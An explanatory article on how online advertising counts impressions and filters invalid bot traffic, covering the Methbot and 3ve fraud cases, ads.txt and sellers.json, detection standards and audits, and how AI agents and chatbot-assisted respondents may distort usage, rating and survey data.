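# What advertising's fight with bots teaches about data distorted by AI agents

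## What is an audience metric, and what makes a visit invalid?

An audience metric is meant to measure how many people did something, such as open a page, see an advertisement, use an app or give a certain answer to a survey. Online, most of these numbers come from logs. A server records each request it receives from a device, and somebody later adds up the records and treats the total as a count of people. But nothing in an ordinary request proves that a person made it, and programs have been loading web pages for about as long as web pages have existed.

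Online advertising faced the consequences early because advertisers pay by the count. The industry calls activity that should not be counted "invalid traffic". Over some decades, it has built standards, shared lists of known bots (programs that automate visits or actions online), detection companies and audits to find and remove that activity. The same problem now affects data unrelated to ads. An AI agent, software in which a language model chooses what to click, type and submit, can use an app, fill in a questionnaire or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Companies and regulators may then treat the records as evidence about people. Advertising has the longest experience with this problem, including mistakes, so it makes sense to begin with how an ad reaches a page and how it is counted.

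### Who sells an ad, and who buys it

An advertiser wants people to see its ad, and a publisher has space to sell on its website or app. They can deal directly, usually with an agency buying on the advertiser's behalf, or trade through automated auctions. In an auction, the advertiser gives its budget and instructions to a buying platform (DSP), the publisher offers its space through a selling platform (SSP), and an exchange matches the two while the page loads. Customers pay separate verification vendors, including DoubleVerify, Integral Ad Science and HUMAN, to check whether ads were visible, whether people or machines received them, and whether they ran in suitable places.

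Ads are usually priced by CPM, the cost of a thousand impressions. An impression is one counted delivery of an ad to a device. Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), which draws on the logs of leading advertisers, put the average CPM for the second quarter of 2026 at $7.90 among advertisers who got the most usable impressions for their money and $6.55 among those who got the fewest. Fiducia reported that the overall average fell from $5.55 in the last quarter of 2025 to $4.42 in the first quarter of 2026. At any of these prices, a single impression costs less than a cent. Transaction costs took 27.2 percent of advertisers' spending in the second quarter.

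### One impression, from page load to invoice

When someone opens a recipe page on a laptop, the page's code requests an ad, and the selling platform sends buying platforms a bid request that describes the ad slot and sometimes the device. The industry's common bidding protocol recommends including the device's internet address and the line of text that identifies its browser, but a seller may leave them out, according to the Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025). A buyer may therefore bid on a visit it knows little about. The council, or MRC, is the US body that sets audience-measurement standards and accredits measurement services after audits.

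Before bidding, the buying platform can look the device up in a vendor's file of suspected bots. The vendor only classifies devices, and the platforms decide whether to bid and whether to serve the ad. A platform can receive a correct warning and still serve the ad.

The frying-pan company wins the auction and its ad is sent to the laptop. The IAB Tech Lab and Media Rating Council's *Desktop Display Impression Measurement Guidelines* (2017) count an impression when the ad has loaded on the user's device and at least begun to render, which means that the browser has started to draw it or add it to the page. The browser then requests a tracking asset, often a single-pixel image, and the ad counter logs the request. A publisher may not count the ads its own server sends out, because that record is the furthest from anyone seeing an ad. It also may not count ads on a page that the browser fetched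 in advance and the user never opened.

An impression can still be valid if no part of the ad appears on the screen. The ad might sit at the foot of the recipe, for example, and the cook might stop reading at the ingredients. The industry has a separate metric, the viewable impression, for ads that had a real chance of being seen. The basic count therefore records less than people take it to mean. *The Anatomy of a Video Impression* (2024), from the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), the trade body for online advertising, describes an impression as "a person's exposure to the content of an advertisement". The log records only that a device drew, or began to draw, an ad.

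Advertisers who bought cheaper impressions ended up paying more for each good one. Fiducia recalculated the price after excluding impressions that were unmeasurable, out of view, fraudulent or on sites made mainly to carry ads. Advertisers who had paid $6.55 per thousand impressions had actually paid $13.80 per thousand good ones, while those who had paid $7.90 had actually paid $11.94.

After delivery, the measurement company reviews its records and removes what it judges invalid. The bill is issued after that, and at $6.55 per thousand, the cook's visit adds about two-thirds of a cent to it.

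For direct deals between agencies and publishers, the 4A's and IAB's *Standard Terms and Conditions for Internet Advertising* (2015) provide for monthly invoices, commonly based on what the publisher actually delivered. Both sides often keep a count, and the agency's governs if both counting systems meet the industry guidelines and the agency's outside ad server offers automated daily reports. If the publisher counts 1,000,000 impressions and the agency's server counts 850,000, the gap exceeds 10 percent, so the two sides must try to reconcile their figures. If they fail, the agency can treat the shortfall as ads still owed or pay for its own count plus 10 percent, which here is 935,000 impressions.

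This rule is sensible for two honest counters with slightly different methods. But it does little against bots, because a bot that both counters log as a person produces no discrepancy between their counts.

Auctions on exchanges fall outside those terms, and each platform's contracts determine who pays for what. The Media Rating Council doesn't set billing rules or see the bills, so removing an impression from a report doesn't automatically mean refunding it. According to the trade publication PPC Land, Google, for example, never bills for invalid activity it catches before invoicing, and credits later invoices for what it catches afterwards.

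### Invalid does not mean fraudulent

Most of the industry uses the definition in the Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020). Traffic is invalid if it fails certain criteria of quality or completeness, or is otherwise not "legitimate traffic that should be included in measurement counts". The definition is nearly circular and deliberately broad. It covers crawlers, hijacked home computers, ads stacked invisibly on top of one another and tricks that make people click by accident. The council classifies invalid traffic by how hard it is to detect. Lists and routine checks can identify general invalid traffic (GIVT), while sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) takes deeper analysis.

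In April 2025, after the ad-technology company Adalytics published examples of ads served to bots, the Media Rating Council explained why the definition doesn't use the word "fraud". Fraud is a legal term that implies intent, which a measurement company often cannot establish from a log, and it is narrower than invalidity. One of the bots in the Adalytics examples belonged to HTTP Archive, a project that loads and records web pages. The bot identifies itself openly and has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013. Its operators aren't seeking ad money, but the ads it loads have no human audience, so an advertiser who pays for those impressions gets nothing in return.

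Visits by humans can also be invalid. Click farms, for example, pay people to click, and these organised clicks are invalid. The rule exempts disclosed reward programmes, in which people get something for viewing ads and nobody is trying to manipulate the measurement, but the council wants known activity of this kind reported separately.

Under this definition, a visit's validity depends on whether its record can serve as evidence for the question the count is supposed to answer. The council describes archiving bots as invalid "for ad measurement", but the same visits can be good data for another purpose. An engineer working out how many servers a website needs should count every crawler, since crawlers use capacity just as human visitors do.

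### Four sources of non-human activity

It helps to sort machine activity by who started it and why, because the technology alone indicates little about either. A language model can drive a program in any of the first three groups below.

For-profit bots are built to produce events that somebody will pay for. According to PPC Land, Methbot, an operation that began in 2014, rented more than 1,900 servers and posed as over 5,000 web domains. The operators of such bots have a financial incentive to make them look human and to change them when a filter starts to work.

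Benign crawlers read the web for purposes such as search, archiving, security checks or gathering text for AI systems. They distort a count only when the person counting fails to remove them. Many identify themselves as robots, but some do not, which makes them harder to remove.

AI agents sent by a person are newer and harder to classify. Somebody asks an agent to find a cheap frying pan, and the agent opens six shopping sites and a review site. No person sees the ads on those pages, but the agent is acting for a real customer with money to spend. The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026) lists this kind of "human-involved" exposure among the grey areas the Council still has to settle.

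Some survey respondents use AI to help them answer. A real person signs up, passes the identity check, pastes the questions into a chatbot and submits what comes back, so no bot ever visits the site. The help ranges from correcting the spelling to supplying the opinion, and it is hard to say at which point the answer stops being the person's own. Advertising's nearest equivalent is the click farm, where a human operates the device but the clicks are still no evidence of what people want.

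Headline figures for bot traffic combine these groups. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a great many websites, found that automated systems made 57.5 percent of requests for web content. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reported that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, blamed AI agents for the surge, but the figure covers automation of every kind. Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) took its narrower figure from data by the company 51Degrees, and also reported that visits from bots that harvest content for AI rose more than 60 percent in a year. Neither the 57.5 percent nor the 13 percent is a share of ad impressions, since much bot traffic never involves an ad, and neither could include people who take surveys with a chatbot open in another window.

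### User, rater, respondent

Outside advertising, an AI agent can enter the data in three roles.

An AI agent that opens an app or website as a user adds to the usage statistics. Some legal obligations depend on these totals. European Union law, for example, applies its heaviest duties only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the Union.

A rater judges the output of an AI system. Developers collect preference data, which are records of which answer raters liked best out of several, and train models to give more answers like the preferred ones. They also use these comparisons to rank models. A company may choose which of two versions to release based on which one raters prefer.

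An AI agent acts as a respondent when it answers a survey. A legislature considering limits on companion chatbots for teenagers will want to know how many teenagers use them, and somebody will probably run a survey to find out.

The effect of false data differs across these roles. False users can only raise a total, but false respondents can move a result in either direction, and a few of them can move it far if they give the same answer. If 20 percent of real teenagers use a companion chatbot, and a tenth of the completed questionnaires come from machines that all answer yes, the survey result will be 28 percent. Damage from false raters may be harder to notice because it is inside a model that has learned from their choices. Automated bidding systems in advertising have a similar problem. They learn from past results, and PPC Land points out that if bots aren't filtered out, the systems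 train on signals that no customer sent.

### Why paying by the count invites false counts

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

In advertising, an honest publisher has to pay for recipes, photographs and writers to attract readers, while a dishonest one can use a program that loads pages. A million false impressions at $6.55 per thousand cost advertisers $6,550, and if fees take the benchmark's 27.2 percent, the seller keeps roughly $4,770. According to PPC Land, a fake impression that isn't filtered out costs almost nothing to make and earns the full price. Honest publishers have to compete with these sellers. Any platform that takes its fee as a share of spending also earns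 money from the false impressions.

The 4A's and IAB terms also let advertisers pay per click, per sales lead or per acquisition. A purchase is harder to fake than a page view, but fraudsters adapt to whatever advertisers pay for. The Media Rating Council's list of sophisticated invalid traffic includes falsified clicks and falsified claims to have caused a sale.

Survey panels that pay for each completed questionnaire, and rating platforms that pay for each judgment, create the same incentive. Usage statistics are somewhat different. People have a reason to inflate them even when nobody pays per user, because investors and customers look at them. A company may also be happy to leave its user count too high, whereas an advertiser loses money on every false impression and so has a reason to hire someone to look for them.

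## How did bots inflate advertising counts?

Two frauds from the 2010s, Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve"), show how advertisers came to be billed for fake ad impressions. Methbot ran from September 2014 until a security company exposed it in December 2016. 3ve ran from about 2015 to late 2018. Both are well documented because US prosecutors charged eight men and had to explain to a court how the money moved. The operators faked the visitors, and for most of the traffic they faked the websites too.

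### Methbot

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018), a Russian citizen named Aleksandr Zhukov ran a company that posed as an ad network. Other ad networks paid it to place their ad tags, which are snippets of code that request an ad, on publishers' pages. Zhukov's group instead put the tags on its own nearly blank pages, labelled each page with the address of a well-known publisher, and used rented servers in Dallas and elsewhere to load the pages.

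The group wrote software that simulated mouse movements, played videos and appeared to be logged in to social networks. It also leased more than 650,000 internet addresses and registered them falsely as home connections, because visits from a data centre would have looked suspicious.

On one day in October 2016, the servers sent out more than 442 million bid requests, each offering an ad slot. About 16 million of these, less than 4 percent, led to an impression. The group recorded about $56,000 in revenue that day, or about $3.50 per thousand impressions. Prosecutors put the total cost to advertisers at more than $7 million, far below the first estimate by White Ops (now HUMAN), the company that exposed the scheme.

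A Brooklyn jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021 after a three-week trial. Trial evidence raised the count to more than 2,000 servers and 6,000 imitated domains, according to *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York. The victims included The New York Times and a children's hospital in Texas. That November, a judge sentenced Zhukov to 10 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $3.8 million. He had made more than $4.8 million from the fraud, according to the same office's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison*. He appealed over the 27-month delay in his case and lost, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Russian National Behind 'Methbot' Loses Bid to Undo Conviction* (2023).

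### 3ve

White Ops and Google found 3ve while assessing the damage from Methbot. At first it looked like a small botnet, a network of computers that criminals control through malicious software, but it grew quickly in 2017. In *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), Google and White Ops estimated that it sent between 3 billion and 12 billion bid requests a day at its peak. The lower figure is for a single buying platform and the higher one is for the whole market, and both are counts of bid requests, not ads sold.

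3ve had three parts, which differed mainly in where the bots ran and how the operators disguised them.

| Operation | Where the browsers ran | Addresses that ad sellers saw | What the operators faked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methbot | Rented data-centre servers | Leased addresses, falsely registered as homes | Visitors and websites |
| 3ve.1 | Data centres | Infected computers and hijacked corporate addresses | Visitors, and mostly websites or apps too |
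| 3ve.2 | Hidden windows on infected computers | Those computers' own addresses | Visitors, and mostly websites too |
| 3ve.3 | Data centres | Other data centres | Visitors; investigators couldn't tell about websites |

In 3ve.2, a hidden browser loaded ads on a real person's computer, through that person's internet connection, possibly while they were using the machine.

Investigators disagreed about the size of the botnet. Prosecutors reported more than 1.7 million computers infected at once, while Google and White Ops counted up to 700,000 active infections. CISA's *3ve*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, gives 1.7 million as the number of internet addresses seen over ten days, including hijacked ones. Prosecutors may have counted each address as a computer, but one computer can account for several addresses because a home connection's address can change.

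3ve.2 led businesses to pay more than $29 million for ads that nobody saw. Malaysian authorities arrested its leader, Sergey Ovsyannikov, in October 2018. The FBI and a group of companies then disabled the servers that controlled the bots, and bid requests fell close to zero within 18 hours. Ovsyannikov and a colleague, Yevgeniy Timchenko, pleaded guilty and were sentenced. A third defendant, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large in May 2022, when the US Attorney's Office published *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts*.

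Industry figures disagreed about whether the prosecutions would deter fraud. AdExchanger's *Conviction Of Russian Ad Fraudster Sets Precedent* quoted a HUMAN executive who said Zhukov's was the first ad fraud case to reach federal criminal prosecution and expected it to make fraudsters think twice. Shailin Dhar, the head of another measurement company, thought a hundred other traffic networks would take Methbot's place. Both work for companies that sell protection against fraud, so neither is neutral. But exposure alone clearly hadn't been enough to stop Ovsyannikov, who had bought Methbot's traffic and advised its programmers. He kept 3ve.2 going for almost two years after White Ops made Methbot public.

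### Why the counts went unchallenged

An advertiser's money reached Zhukov through a chain of companies. The buying platform paid a selling platform, which paid an ad network, which might pay another network. Some of these companies were resellers, which sold ad space belonging to somebody else. A buyer could easily know nothing about the company at the other end of the chain. 3ve's operators spread their sales over more than 60,000 seller accounts, which made the traffic appear to come from many unrelated sellers. After White Ops exposed Methbot, the IAB told the industry there was evidence that "multiple supply sources and their clients" had acted as intermediaries.

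Most of these companies also earned more when they handled more ads. In December 2016, according to prosecutors, an employee of an ad network sent Ovsyannikov a list of publishers' domains and asked for more traffic. The next day, Timchenko added ten of the domains to the group's list of sites to imitate. The network later paid more than $340,000 for that month's traffic. Prosecutors didn't say in the indictment whether the employee knew the traffic was fake.

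Sergey Denisoff, another reseller, whom police later arrested over Methbot, said that his ad network had earned $10 million to $12 million between 2012 and 2016. According to Sophos' *9th Methbot suspect arrested in massive clickfraud ring*, he told investigators that his customers, the agencies and ad networks, should have realized that few people would visit the domains involved. Denisoff had an obvious motive to spread the blame, but anyone who opened the pages could have seen that some contained only filler text.

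Zhukov similarly testified that he had met the online economy's demand for cheap traffic, whatever its source, according to a WIRED article carried by Magzter. The jury rejected this defence, but it may be partly right as a description of the market. Augustine Fou, a digital marketer quoted in Pixel Envy's *Advertising to Bots*, says the exchanges "deliberately looked the other way".

The court records support a milder version of that charge. Prosecutors listed the buying and selling platforms among the victims, and the fraudsters worked hard to deceive them. Ovsyannikov's group checked whether security companies had flagged any of more than 9.7 million addresses, which would have been pointless if nobody was filtering. Zhukov advertised that his traffic could get through the filters. So the platforms looked for bots, but they earned fees from the ones they missed, which gave them little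 reason to look harder.

### Domain spoofing, and the lists that answer it

Domain spoofing is the sale of cheap or worthless ad space under a reputable publisher's name. It is profitable because advertisers bid more for space on a known newspaper's site than on an unknown one. A bid request is a message in which the sender fills in the website's name. Methbot's servers could therefore offer ad space on a blank page under a newspaper's name, and buyers had no standard way to check with the newspaper whether it was involved in the sale.

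The IAB Tech Lab, the industry's technical standards body, introduced a public list called ads.txt in 2017 to close this gap, and later a companion list called sellers.json. Suppose the frying-pan company receives an offer of space on a recipe site. Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2022), in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*, describe the checks its buying platform can make:

1. The bid request gives the site's domain, the exchange and a seller ID, which is the number of the account that will receive the money. The platform looks in the recipe site's ads.txt file for a line with that exchange and that ID. If there is no such line, the seller is unauthorised.
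2. The line also gives the type of account. DIRECT means that the publisher controls the account, and RESELLER means that somebody else may sell the space.
3. The platform looks up the ID in the exchange's sellers.json file, which lists everyone the exchange may pay. A DIRECT account should appear there as a publisher, and a RESELLER account as an intermediary.
4. If the space has passed through several companies, the bid request should contain a record of them. Each company that handles the payment adds an entry, as *A Network Routing Approach to Supply Path Optimization in Programmatic Advertising* (2026) explains. The platform checks every link in turn, back to the publisher.

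A seller like Zhukov would fail at step 1, since no newspaper would have listed his account. Google and White Ops applied this test to the bid requests that 3ve sent in early 2018 and found that 80.3 percent came from unauthorised sellers. The industry could have blocked these requests if every company had enforced the lists. But 19.6 percent came from sellers that the named sites had authorised. If the same share held at the peak, at least 590 million requests a day would have passed. The standard was also new then, and fraudsters have since had years to adjust to it.

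### Who uses the lists, and how well

More than 500,000 domains had published an ads.txt file by November 2018, according to Google and White Ops. In February 2022, Vekaria and colleagues found files on about 20,000 of the 100,000 most popular websites. A year later, Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues checked almost 7 million sites and collected 456,971 files (*The Devil is in the Details*, 2023). These shares look low partly because many websites sell no ads.

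The files' contents are a bigger problem. Papadogiannakis and colleagues compared the publishers' files with those of the exchanges and found more than 26,000 seller IDs with conflicting account types, at 421 ad networks. Some of these are surely honest mistakes, but others are harder to excuse. One ID appeared as DIRECT on 42,412 websites, as if a single publisher owned them all, although the network that issued it lists it as an intermediary's. They also found 30 resellers that had registered as publishers, which can bring a higher price because advertisers prefer to buy direct.

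An ad can also pass every basic check and still run on a site the exchange never approved. Vekaria and colleagues give the example of a respectable sports site that lends its seller ID to a disreputable one for a share of the revenue. The second site lists the ID in its ads.txt file, the exchange recognises the account, and the buyer assumes the exchange has vetted the site. The industry calls this dark pooling. Buyers can't reject every shared ID, because a company that owns ten websites may legitimately use one account for all of them.

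Papadogiannakis and colleagues found almost 15,000 such pools of unrelated sites. They could identify the owners of only 3,981 websites, so the true number is probably higher. Vekaria and colleagues found ads from 55 reputable brands on misinformation sites. Sites in a dark pool were nearly 20 percent more likely to attract such ads. The sites may have differed in other ways, but this correlation is what one would expect if pooling works.

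The lists work only if people fill them in truthfully and buyers act on what they find. Papadogiannakis and colleagues note that nobody verifies that companies implement them properly. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) concludes that the standards can't prevent this kind of fraud without enforcement.

### A real seller with fake visitors

Even perfect lists would contain no information about the audience. Advertisers could use them to check that the recipe site's owner is the one selling the space, but not whether the site's visitors are people or bots.

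Some fraudsters sell visits instead of ad space. Google and White Ops describe this as common, and saw signs of it in all three parts of 3ve. A publisher who wants more readers pays a supplier for traffic, perhaps believing that the supplier will advertise the site, and the supplier sends bots. If 100,000 bots each load a page with three ads, the site gains 300,000 impressions, worth $1,965 at $6.55 per thousand. Because the domain is genuine and the seller is authorised, somebody has to examine the visits to discover that the audience is fake.

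### When the visitor is human

Proving that a person was there doesn't prove that a click is valid either. Click-farm workers produce invalid clicks by tapping on ads, often on many phones at once. They are real people using real devices, so they should pass a test that separates people from programs. Their clicks will also pass an ads.txt check if the site's file lists the seller of the ad space.

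The Media Rating Council's exemption for disclosed reward programmes would cover, for example, a mobile game that gives players an extra life for watching a 30-second ad. Players watch to get the extra life, but they might also want the product, and an advertiser who knows about the reward can decide what such a view is worth. If a reseller mixes these views into ordinary traffic without disclosing the reward, the advertiser pays as much for them as for ordinary views.

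## How is invalid traffic detected and removed?

Measurement companies look for invalid traffic in the records that visits leave behind. Some are independent verification vendors, and others are ad platforms that count their own impressions. To be accredited, they must follow the Media Rating Council's 2020 standard, which council staff extended in *2024 IVT Interim Updates* (Ivie, Oliveri and Pinelli, 2024). A company collects signals about each impression, compares them with lists, runs simple checks, and looks for subtler patterns. It then removes the impressions it judges invalid and reports the count before and after removal.

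The council is also writing rules on AI. It plans to publish a first draft for comment in early 2027 and a second by mid-2027 (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*). Until then, the existing standard also applies to companies that use AI to detect bots.

### Collecting signals

A vendor usually gets its information from a tag, which is code in the ad or on the page that runs in the visitor's browser. The Media Rating Council lists more than twenty fields that companies should record where they can. These include the time, the device's internet address, the browser's description of itself, the full address of the page, and the page the visitor came from. For video ads, companies also record how much of the ad played.

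A single field proves little, because a program can send false values for many of them. Fields are more useful in combination. If one field identifies a browser as a phone's, but others show that it lacks features every such phone has, the first field is probably false.

Records of visits often lack some fields because browsers and privacy laws limit what companies can collect. Ivie and colleagues require vendors to assess at least once a year how much their detection depends on IP addresses, browser descriptions and the tracking of individual users. Vendors must also consider whether bot operators are passing off evasion as privacy protection, but they shouldn't call a visit invalid just because a privacy setting has removed a field.

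On platforms that require accounts, a company may use account details as evidence that its users are genuine, but it has to validate the accounts repeatedly and keep analysing their activity.

### General invalid traffic: lists and simple checks

Every accredited digital service must remove general invalid traffic (GIVT). Companies find it mainly by checking traffic against shared lists. The IAB Tech Lab keeps a list of known bots and crawlers. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG), an industry body that fights ad fraud, keeps a list of data-centre addresses from which nobody expects human visitors.

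For data-centre traffic, the Media Rating Council requires companies at least to filter addresses at Amazon, Google and Microsoft's hosting services that are a consistent source of invalid traffic. Companies can't discard everything from a data centre, because some people browse through a remote computer there and some networks route ordinary users through one.

Other checks do not need a list. A visit fails if the software identifies itself as something other than a browser, or if the device cannot display images. An ad measuring one pixel by one pixel also fails. Companies also look at timing and repetition, since a program may send requests faster than a person could, or at very regular intervals.

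Simple rules can also remove traffic from real people. A company that removes every browser whose description contains the letters "bot" will lose anyone whose phone has those letters in its model name. The council therefore requires lists of exceptions.

These methods work well on careless bots and on bots that identify themselves. Methbot's operators anticipated these methods and registered their data-centre addresses as home connections.

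### Sophisticated invalid traffic: combined analysis

Analysts have to combine several kinds of evidence, often from more than one advertising campaign, to find sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT). SIVT includes click farms, stacked ads, emulators (software that imitates a device such as a phone), and cookie stuffing (planting or altering browser cookies to falsify a user's history).

Infected home computers, like those in 3ve.2, are especially hard to filter because the bot and the owner share a machine and an internet address. Under the 2020 standard, the vendor must filter out the bot's activity but try to keep the owner's. The vendor may write a rule based on how much of a machine's activity is invalid, if it has data to justify the rule.

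Vendors keep most of their methods secret, but the Media Rating Council names a few general ones. Vendors can set traps for bots, use properly tested captchas, or recognise a device by its combination of settings (fingerprinting). They can also train machine-learning models on past traffic, but they must then test each model on data it wasn't trained on and have people review the cases where it is weak. The reviewers' decisions should go back into the model at least several times a year.

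The 2024 update added a check for domain spoofing. If a vendor receives reliable information about which site a bid request named, it should compare that site with the one where the ad ran. A mismatch could come from a spelling mistake or a properly disclosed arrangement between two sites, so the vendor needs a procedure for telling these cases apart from falsification, which is the only kind of mismatch that counts as SIVT.

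The Media Rating Council strongly encourages SIVT detection but leaves it optional for many accredited services. It requires SIVT detection from companies that report audiences by characteristics such as age, or that credit ads with causing sales. In the second quarter of 2026, the council renewed accreditation for HUMAN's detection of both GIVT and SIVT, but renewed accreditation for the ad server Innovid's impression counts with only GIVT removed (Media Rating Council, 2026). Advertisers therefore have to check what a service's accreditation covers.

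Google estimates in its *Description of Methodology* for Google Ads that GIVT makes up about 80 percent of invalid clicks and 79 percent of invalid video impressions. For one type of video ad, which advertisers pay for only if the viewer watches 30 seconds (or all of a shorter ad) or interacts with it, the share is 18 percent. Google attributes the lower figure to the format. These percentages cover only the invalid traffic that Google caught. The bots it missed are more likely to be sophisticated ones, so GIVT's true share is probably lower. The Media Rating Council considers it "very likely" that a material amount of SIVT goes undetected.

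### Why SIVT becomes GIVT

Traffic can move from SIVT to GIVT as the industry learns to recognise it. Suppose a vendor spends weeks tracing strange traffic to a small, unlisted data centre. The traffic is SIVT because finding it took an investigation. The vendor then reports the data centre's addresses to the industry bodies. If TAG adds them to its list, any company can filter the traffic automatically, so it becomes GIVT.

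The Media Rating Council wants companies to filter traffic with the same lists because two honest companies with different filters will produce different counts, and buyers and sellers will argue over the bill. Shared lists should bring the counts closer together. They also let smaller companies benefit from investigations they couldn't have afforded.

But sharing a discovery can alert the people running the bots. A vendor may therefore withhold information from the industry if it can show auditors evidence of that risk.

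AI may make routine filtering harder. In its July 2026 guidance, the Media Rating Council listed the growing number of declared AI crawlers as a complication for general invalid traffic (GIVT). It also listed crawlers that hide or falsify their identity, and sophisticated invalid traffic (SIVT) that imitates human behaviour more closely.

### Gross, net and total net

Once a company has classified the traffic, it reports up to three totals. Suppose the frying-pan company's campaign produces 1,000,000 impressions, of which 50,000 are GIVT and 30,000 are SIVT. The gross count includes all 1,000,000. The net count excludes GIVT and is 950,000, and the total net count excludes both and is 920,000.

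The company must show gross and net figures for every campaign, and it adds the total net figure if it detects SIVT. It reports SIVT only as a total for the campaign, because a bot's operator could use a breakdown by impression to learn which visits exposed the bot. For Google Ads, Google doesn't report even the GIVT and SIVT totals separately, and gives only the rough shares above. The council permits this as an exception if the company can document the risk. For Ad Manager, a Google service used by publishers, Google's *Description of methodology* lists both unfiltered and filtered counts of impressions.

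Companies are not allowed to label the remaining traffic "human", for several reasons given by the Media Rating Council. Filters miss some bots, and some traffic can't be classified at all. The SIVT rules don't require a company to verify that a person was present. Some invalid traffic, such as a click farm's, also comes from people. The company can accurately say only that it looked for reasons to exclude the 920,000 impressions and found none.

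Companies must also report separately any traffic they know a publisher bought from a supplier. 3ve's operators profited from publishers buying traffic. If companies can't tell whether a publisher bought the traffic, they must label its source unknown. They must filter out purchased traffic that is disguised or behaves like a robot.

Since the 2024 update, vendors that detect SIVT also have to report the invalid share for each website or app with enough activity. If 60 percent of the measured traffic on a site is invalid, the other 40 percent still counts, because the council doesn't allow vendors to reject valid visits based on where they occurred. But an advertiser who sees that figure can stop buying ads on the site.

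### Filtering before the bid or after the ad

A company can filter suspected bots before anyone buys the ad (pre-bid filtering) or remove them from the count afterwards (back-end filtration). The Media Rating Council requires back-end filtration, even though the ad has already gone to a bot by then. It does not require pre-bid filtering, and recommends it only with caution.

Its main reason is that a bot's operator can see blocking. When the bot stops receiving ads, the operator learns that it was detected. The operator can then gradually work out what the vendor detects by comparing versions of the bot that get ads with versions that don't. If the ad arrives as usual and the vendor deletes the impression later, the operator learns much less.

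Pre-bid filtering also relies on less evidence. Before the ad loads, a platform can only compare the request with a record of past behaviour. After it loads, the vendor has signals from the impression itself. The pre-bid files that DoubleVerify and HUMAN supply are built from back-end observations, which is another reason the council insists on back-end work.

In its April 2025 statement, the Media Rating Council said that pre-bid filtering can hide a site's bot problem. If a platform blocks most of a site's bots before they are counted, the site's reported rate of invalid traffic falls, and advertisers lose a warning about the site.

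Advertisers still have good reasons to want pre-bid filtering. It saves them money immediately and deprives the seller of income, whereas back-end filtration helps them only if it leads to a refund or a smaller bill. The council accepts these reasons and accredits pre-bid services whose vendors also use back-end filtration. DoubleVerify and HUMAN already had this accreditation when Integral Ad Science received it in June 2026.

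A platform can reduce the risk by blocking only bots on the public lists, which reveals little because their operators can already find out that they are listed. Alternatively, a company can mark a bid request as invalid, let the ad run anyway, and leave the impression out of the count. Google mostly filters traffic afterward, so the browser or bot gets no sign that it has been flagged. Google says it has historically blocked less than 2 percent of ad requests.

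The council supports its warning mainly with reasoning, and gives no figures for how quickly a visible filter loses its value. For independent evidence from social networks, DeKoven, Pottinger and colleagues (2018), in *Following Their Footsteps*, ran controlled experiments against services that automate activity on users' accounts. They found that the services could react differently when their artificial actions were openly blocked than when the actions were removed after a delay, and that each approach had trade-offs. So visibility affects how operators respond, at least in that market, but an advertiser can't tell from this whether the longer life of a hidden filter is worth the ads served to bots in the meantime.

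### Who checks a secret method?

If vendors published their filtering rules, fraudsters would adapt, but if the rules stay secret, advertisers can't tell whether the filter works or whether they are paying for the right clicks. NYU Stern's account of an early court case over Google's click charges calls this the fundamental problem of paying per click.

In Lane's Gifts v. Google, the two sides agreed on a $90 million settlement that allowed an outside expert to examine Google's detection methods. The expert, New York University information systems professor Alexander Tuzhilin, wrote in *The Lane's Gifts v. Google Report* that he visited Google's campus three times and examined internal documents. He judged the company's efforts "reasonable", according to ClickZ's *Google's Click-Fraud Efforts Deemed 'Reasonable'*, but advertisers still couldn't check the filter themselves.

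Independent accounting firms now audit each accredited service every year. According to the Media Rating Council, the auditors inspect code, test the company's controls, analyse data and run test activity through the live system. They also check that vendors apply the bot and data-centre lists. Google discloses the details of its filters only to these auditors.

Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Media Rating Council*, notes that the audited company pays for its own audit, which can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. This isn't unusual, since companies also pay their financial auditors, but it gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. The council's members review the results, and the letters stating what each accreditation covers are now public.

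An audit can establish that a vendor has sensible methods and follows them, but not how many bots got through, since no one has a complete list of bots to compare with the vendor's results. The council says it cannot determine whether a vendor has found all SIVT, and it doesn't require vendors to find all of it.

The Media Rating Council suggests that customers who rely on AI-based detection ask vendors what they treat as the truth when they train a model, how they test the model in live use, and how often they change the method. A vendor could answer all of these questions without revealing much to a fraudster.

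A bot operator could hire a verification vendor and use its reports to see which bots the vendor had caught, much as Ovsyannikov's group checked whether security companies had flagged its addresses. The 2020 standard therefore requires vendors to vet their clients. They should ask, for example, why a small company with little advertising wants repeated free tests. They may also give a new client less detailed reports until they know more about it.

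### The decision rate

Sometimes a vendor doesn't have enough information to judge an impression. The tag may fail to load, the browser may withhold information, or a bot may interfere with the tag. The decision rate is the share of impressions the vendor had enough information to judge.

The Media Rating Council gives an example with 100 impressions:

| Information the vendor received | Impressions | Status |
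|---|---:|---|
| Full | 80 | Judged |
| Partial, but enough to support a decision | 5 | Judged |
| Partial, and not enough | 5 | Unknown |
| None | 10 | Unknown |

The vendor classified 85 of the 100 as either valid or invalid, so its decision rate is 85 percent. It calculates its rate of invalid traffic from those 85 alone and reports the other 15 as unknown.

Vendors must not classify unknown impressions as valid or invalid without evidence. If they counted unknown impressions as valid, a bot could pass by preventing the tag from working. Counting them as invalid would discard impressions from people whose browsers protect their privacy, and the sites those people visit would lose money.

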